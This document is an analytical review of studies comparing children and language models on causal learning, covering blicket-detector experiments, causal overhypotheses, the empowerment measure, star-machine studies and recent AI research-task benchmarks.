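In KiVA, participants get all their evidence from pictures. With the blicket detector, children can also produce evidence themselves by choosing what to test. In the 2023 preprint, Yiu and colleagues wrote that four-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets this way, while LLMs given the same data in words struggled. The experiments were Kosoy's, and her own papers report more mixed results.

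With three blocks, there are eleven ways the machine could work. In seven of them, any one blicket switches it on, and in the other four it needs two blickets together. Someone who already knows that the machine needs two has only four possibilities left to test. A general principle like this about how a kind of system works is called a causal overhypothesis, and it narrows the specific guesses worth testing. People use one when they try the wall switches to turn on the light in an unfamiliar flat.

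### Kosoy's experiments with children and models

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a virtual detector to test 85 children aged 4 and 5 at a science museum. Each child first watched a video of two machines. About half saw that one machine needed a single blicket and the other needed two. The rest saw tests that fitted many rules. Every child then got a third machine with three new objects, two of them blickets, and could experiment for as long as they liked.

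On average, the children switched the machine on within half a minute but experimented for about three minutes in total. Of those who had seen both rules, 71% ran enough tests for an ideal reasoner to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the others. They had evidently learned something general from the video that they could use with new objects. The children explored about as much when the machine needed two blickets as when it needed one, although adults find the two-blicket rule harder.

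The children's answers were less impressive than the 2023 description suggests. They were more likely to call an object a blicket if it was one, but they made mistakes. The researchers didn't ask them to choose between the two rules, because it is hard to get a meaningful answer to that question from children so young. The evidence that they learned an overhypothesis therefore comes mainly from how they explored.

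The children also ran more tests than an ideal program, which needed at most four on average. They ran between 9 and 15, depending on the group, and often repeated a combination. Kosoy and colleagues doubt that this was carelessness. About two-thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order, which makes sense if order might matter. Repeating a test is also reasonable if the machine might be unreliable. The program didn't check for either possibility because its designers had left them out.

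In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared children with LLMs by describing the task in words to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The models got a description of the demonstrations and a full set of results for the new machine, rather than the children's own tests, so they had nothing to explore. When the demonstrations covered both rules, the models picked the right rule in five cases out of six but named exactly the right blickets in only three. GPT-3 also listed objects that belonged to the other machines. When the demonstrations were ambiguous, one answer in six named exactly the right blickets.

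Yiu and colleagues reported that models struggled to extract overhypotheses, but in these results the rule was the easier part. However, two of the five correct choices came from prompts that stated both rules outright, which nobody did for the children. A dozen answers from two models are also too few to draw a firm conclusion from.

It is also unclear whether the comparison favoured the children or the models. In the 2026 nexiom experiment, adults who chose their own tests did better than adults who watched the same tests, so giving the models a list of results may have put them at a disadvantage. But the models also did not have to decide what to test, a task that many of the children did not finish.

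LaMDA's training data included text about blickets, and some other models' data probably did too. Kosoy and colleagues renamed the objects and gave LaMDA four versions of this task, on which it scored between 0.44 and 1.12 out of 5. Describing both rules to it made no consistent difference. The prompts for GPT-3 and PaLM used the original word, which should have helped them if anything. Familiarity with the studies is therefore a poor explanation for the early failures, but it could have contributed to later successes.

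The 2023 argument made an exception for reinforcement learning, which Kosoy's team also tested. After up to 120,000 rounds of practice on a simplified detector, the team's programs did well on arrangements they had practised and badly on ones the researchers had held back. Learning from the results of their own actions was evidently not enough here, but the programs may have needed more variety than the handful of possible arrangements provided.

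### Blicket detectors in 2025 and 2026

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, found that LLMs that chose their own tests reliably identified disjunctive rules but still struggled with conjunctive ones, even when the evidence was equally good. The bias appeared in models of different sizes and from different companies. Most models also fell short when given ideal evidence, so poor exploration was only part of the problem.

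Adults have a similar bias and young children do not, so GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have inherited it from their training data. If so, it would be a good example of transmission as the 2023 paper uses the term, because the models would have picked up an adult habit of thinking whether or not it suited the evidence. The researchers greatly reduced the bias by having the models list possible rules and cross off those the evidence contradicted.

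*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 LLMs with people on 11 problems in which two causes can produce the same effect. For example, if the grass is wet, learning that it has rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on, but people tend not to adjust for this enough. Most of the models did not show this bias. The problems tested judgements about causes and did not require anyone to discover a cause by experiment.

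By June 2026 GPT-5 could solve most conjunctive machines. Part of the remaining difficulty comes from the rule itself. Conjunctive rules would take both people and models longer to work out even if they had no bias. Samiei and colleagues start with 32 possible explanations for a four-object machine and measure each test by how many it rules out. A test that halves the number gives one bit of information. Seeing a single object light up the machine rules out many explanations. When a pair lights it up, one of the two might have been enough, and it takes more tests to find out.

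Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the company Amigo AI. They told Claude the two possible rules, and it identified the correct rule and the blickets every time. In a harder version, they changed the rule without warning after the machine lit up three times, and Claude answered correctly in 96 of 110 runs. Twelve of its 14 mistakes came from stopping immediately after the change, before seeing any result under the new rule. It was right in 79 of the 81 runs where it did see one.

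Alderete and colleagues say that current AI agents cannot revise their set of possible rules when the evidence demands it, and they offer extra software to help. Claude's results without the software don't fit that claim well, at least for this change. Claude had more trouble when the new rule required three objects together, getting 80% correct. When the right objects worked only 70% of the time, accuracy was between 73% and 77%, and the extra software didn't help.

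The four-year-olds seemed to repeat their tests partly to check whether the machine was unreliable. Someone who keeps testing after finding the answer looks inefficient if the machine never changes, but is more likely to notice if it does. No children tried the harder versions, so it is unknown whether they would have done better than Claude.

### Empowerment

A child who keeps experimenting after the light comes on must want something besides the light. In the December 2025 preprint of a paper for *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, Yiu and colleagues suggest that children look for things they can control in many different ways. They borrow a measure called empowerment from Daniel Polani and colleagues, who introduced it in 2005 while studying how intelligence might emerge even in very simple organisms. The usual formula is:

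*Empowerment* = max over *p(a)* of *I(A; O)*

*A* is the action, *O* is the outcome, and *p(a)* is how often the agent chooses each action. The mutual information, *I(A; O)*, is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is the largest reduction that any mix of actions can produce. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

Suppose a machine has three slots, a person uses each equally often, and a star comes out. The table shows the mutual information for three such machines.

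| Machine | Uncertainty about the star | Uncertainty once the slot is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the same size | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Makes one of three sizes at random | log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Makes a different size for each slot | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

The first machine's results don't vary, and a person can't control the second's. Even with the third machine, a person who used only one slot would get 0 bits, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to vary its actions. A fourth slot that made a fourth size would raise the third machine's figure to 2 bits.

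AI researchers have often tried to make programs explore by rewarding them for finding something new or surprising. Such a program can get stuck in front of a television showing static because every frame is new, which is known as the "noisy TV" problem. Empowerment avoids this problem because nothing the program does affects the static, so the mutual information is zero. Some curiosity rewards avoid it too. Samiei's measure counts the explanations that a test rules out, and a learner who already knows that the static is random can't rule out any more explanations by watching it.

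Seeking empowerment could mislead an agent in a different way, because empowerment measures how many outcomes the agent can choose between, whether or not any of them is useful. For example, a dial with a thousand barely distinguishable settings would score higher than a switch that opens the only door.

### The link between control and causes

Yiu and colleagues argue that learning about causes and gaining empowerment support each other. An action that has high mutual information with an outcome reliably changes that outcome, as an intervention on a cause does. A child who seeks control will therefore find causes, and knowing them gives the child more control. For example, a child who discovers that a stick moves whatever it touches can later use one to fetch a toy.

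Looking for effects they can control could also make children's search for causes easier, because they can start without listing every possible causal model. Working out which of those models best fits the evidence soon takes too much computation. Mutual information is also hard to calculate exactly, so Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may begin by noticing which outcomes follow which actions.

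That shortcut can mislead. For example, someone who carries an umbrella only on cloudy days will find that carrying it predicts rain. The formula excludes such cases if the agent chooses its actions independently of the weather, but a child who only notices correlations could conclude that carrying the umbrella causes rain.

The formula also doesn't measure what a child knows. The third machine in the table scores 1.58 bits even for somebody who has never seen it. Knowing a cause doesn't always bring control. A child who learns that the moon causes the tides gains no control over them, because intervening on the moon is only hypothetical. Yiu and colleagues accept that existing mathematics doesn't fully capture the link between causal knowledge and empowerment, and say that a formal link would be desirable. They argue that an accurate causal model "necessarily" increases empowerment, but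 they haven't yet proved it.

Studies of babies give the idea some support. In experiments from the 1970s, psychologists tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, and babies as young as three months learned to kick to move it. In similar experiments, babies kept kicking or turning their heads after they had stopped looking at the result, except for a quick glance to check that it still worked. They smiled when the effect depended on what they did, but not when it happened regardless. A reward for seeing the mobile move would not explain this behaviour well.

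### The star machines

For their test, Yiu and colleagues built the three machines in the table, with slots of different sizes. In the first study, 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults watched 27 demonstrations, three for each slot, and all the demonstrations stayed visible on the screen. Each machine then got an extra-small slot, and participants had to make an extra-small star. The right choice was the new slot on the machine whose output size followed the slot size, and 46.25% of children and 80.83% of adults chose it.

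A child who matched the smallest slot to the smallest star, without considering how the machines differed, would be right a third of the time. If everyone who didn't understand the machines guessed this way, only about a fifth of the children understood them. The other tasks suggest better understanding. When participants had to make hats of different sizes, children chose a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%. For a dim light bulb, 48% of children and 69% of adults succeeded, compared with 17% expected by chance, though nobody had shown them that the machines could change brightness.

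The researchers also asked participants which machine they would keep. For work, which meant making new things, 48.75% of children and 75% of adults chose the machine that was both variable and controllable. For play, 31.25% of children and 59.17% of adults chose it.

The play question tests the theory better because it sets no goal. Anyone who wants to make a small hat should choose a machine that reliably makes small things, so that choice shows that children understand the machines but doesn't show that they enjoy control. When asked about play, the children had no clear preference. Yiu and colleagues note that children chose the random machine more often for play than for work. They think children may be especially interested in information, but also that children's answers may be noisier. Noise would fit the result, since children who found the play question vague and answered at random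 would choose each machine about a third of the time.

The second study, with 66 children aged 5 to 10 and 60 adults, used two machines. On one, the slot determined a star's size while its brightness varied at random. On the other, the slot determined brightness while size varied at random. To make things bigger, 72.73% of children and 80% of adults chose the size machine. To make things brighter, 71.21% of children and 88.33% of adults chose the brightness machine. The participants had clearly noticed which feature they could control on each machine and ignored the random one. But both machines offer the same total empowerment, 1.58 bits, so the results don't show that people prefer more of it.

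Participants couldn't choose what to investigate in either study. In the first they watched, and in the second they dropped in the stars themselves but had to use every slot equally. The controllable machines also worked intuitively, with bigger slots making bigger stars, and some people may have preferred them for that reason. Neither study tested an AI system, so the results don't show that a model would do worse or that rewarding a model for empowerment would help it learn causes.

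Observe-or-bet tasks, which Yiu used in a 2024 conference study, are better at showing how much people value information. On each turn, a player either watches what happens and earns nothing, or bets without immediately learning the result. A player who watches gives up the chance to earn something on that turn, so they must want the information. Yiu's 2025 study of how children design their own curriculum for a hard task also gave them more freedom than the star machines did.

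### Experiments on AI systems

Yiu and colleagues open the empowerment paper by saying that LLMs have "very limited" abilities to infer and learn causes, citing studies from 2021 to 2024. That description fits LaMDA, but not GPT-5 on the nexiom machine or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the standard blicket tasks.

Newer models also run useful experiments on much larger problems. For *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research tasks, chosen so that the models could not have seen the solutions in training. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Limited to 40 hours on one AI chip, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the baseline set by 24 human experts under the same limits, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The models' efficiency with computing power has doubled about every three months since December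 2025.

Changing how an AI system is trained and measuring the result is an intervention in Yiu's sense. Opus 5.5 did this better than professionals, so "very limited" no longer fairly describes how well the best models learn causes.

AI research, however, is thoroughly documented. A model trained on thousands of papers about training AI has already learned which kinds of change tend to matter and which measurements to trust. These are good overhypotheses, so it can use its experiments to choose between specific guesses. The human experts had this advantage too. Jaffe and Sherburn report that progress on their tasks has come from shallow and moderate optimisation rather than novel ideas. The results of their tasks are also easy to check, and the models didn't have to decide which problems were worth studying.

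A learner facing an unfamiliar machine may not know what kinds of cause to consider. Alderete and colleagues told Claude the two standard rules, so its perfect score doesn't show that it could have thought of them itself. Children find this hard too. Among Kosoy's four- and five-year-olds who hadn't been shown both rules, only about a third gathered enough evidence to identify the blickets.
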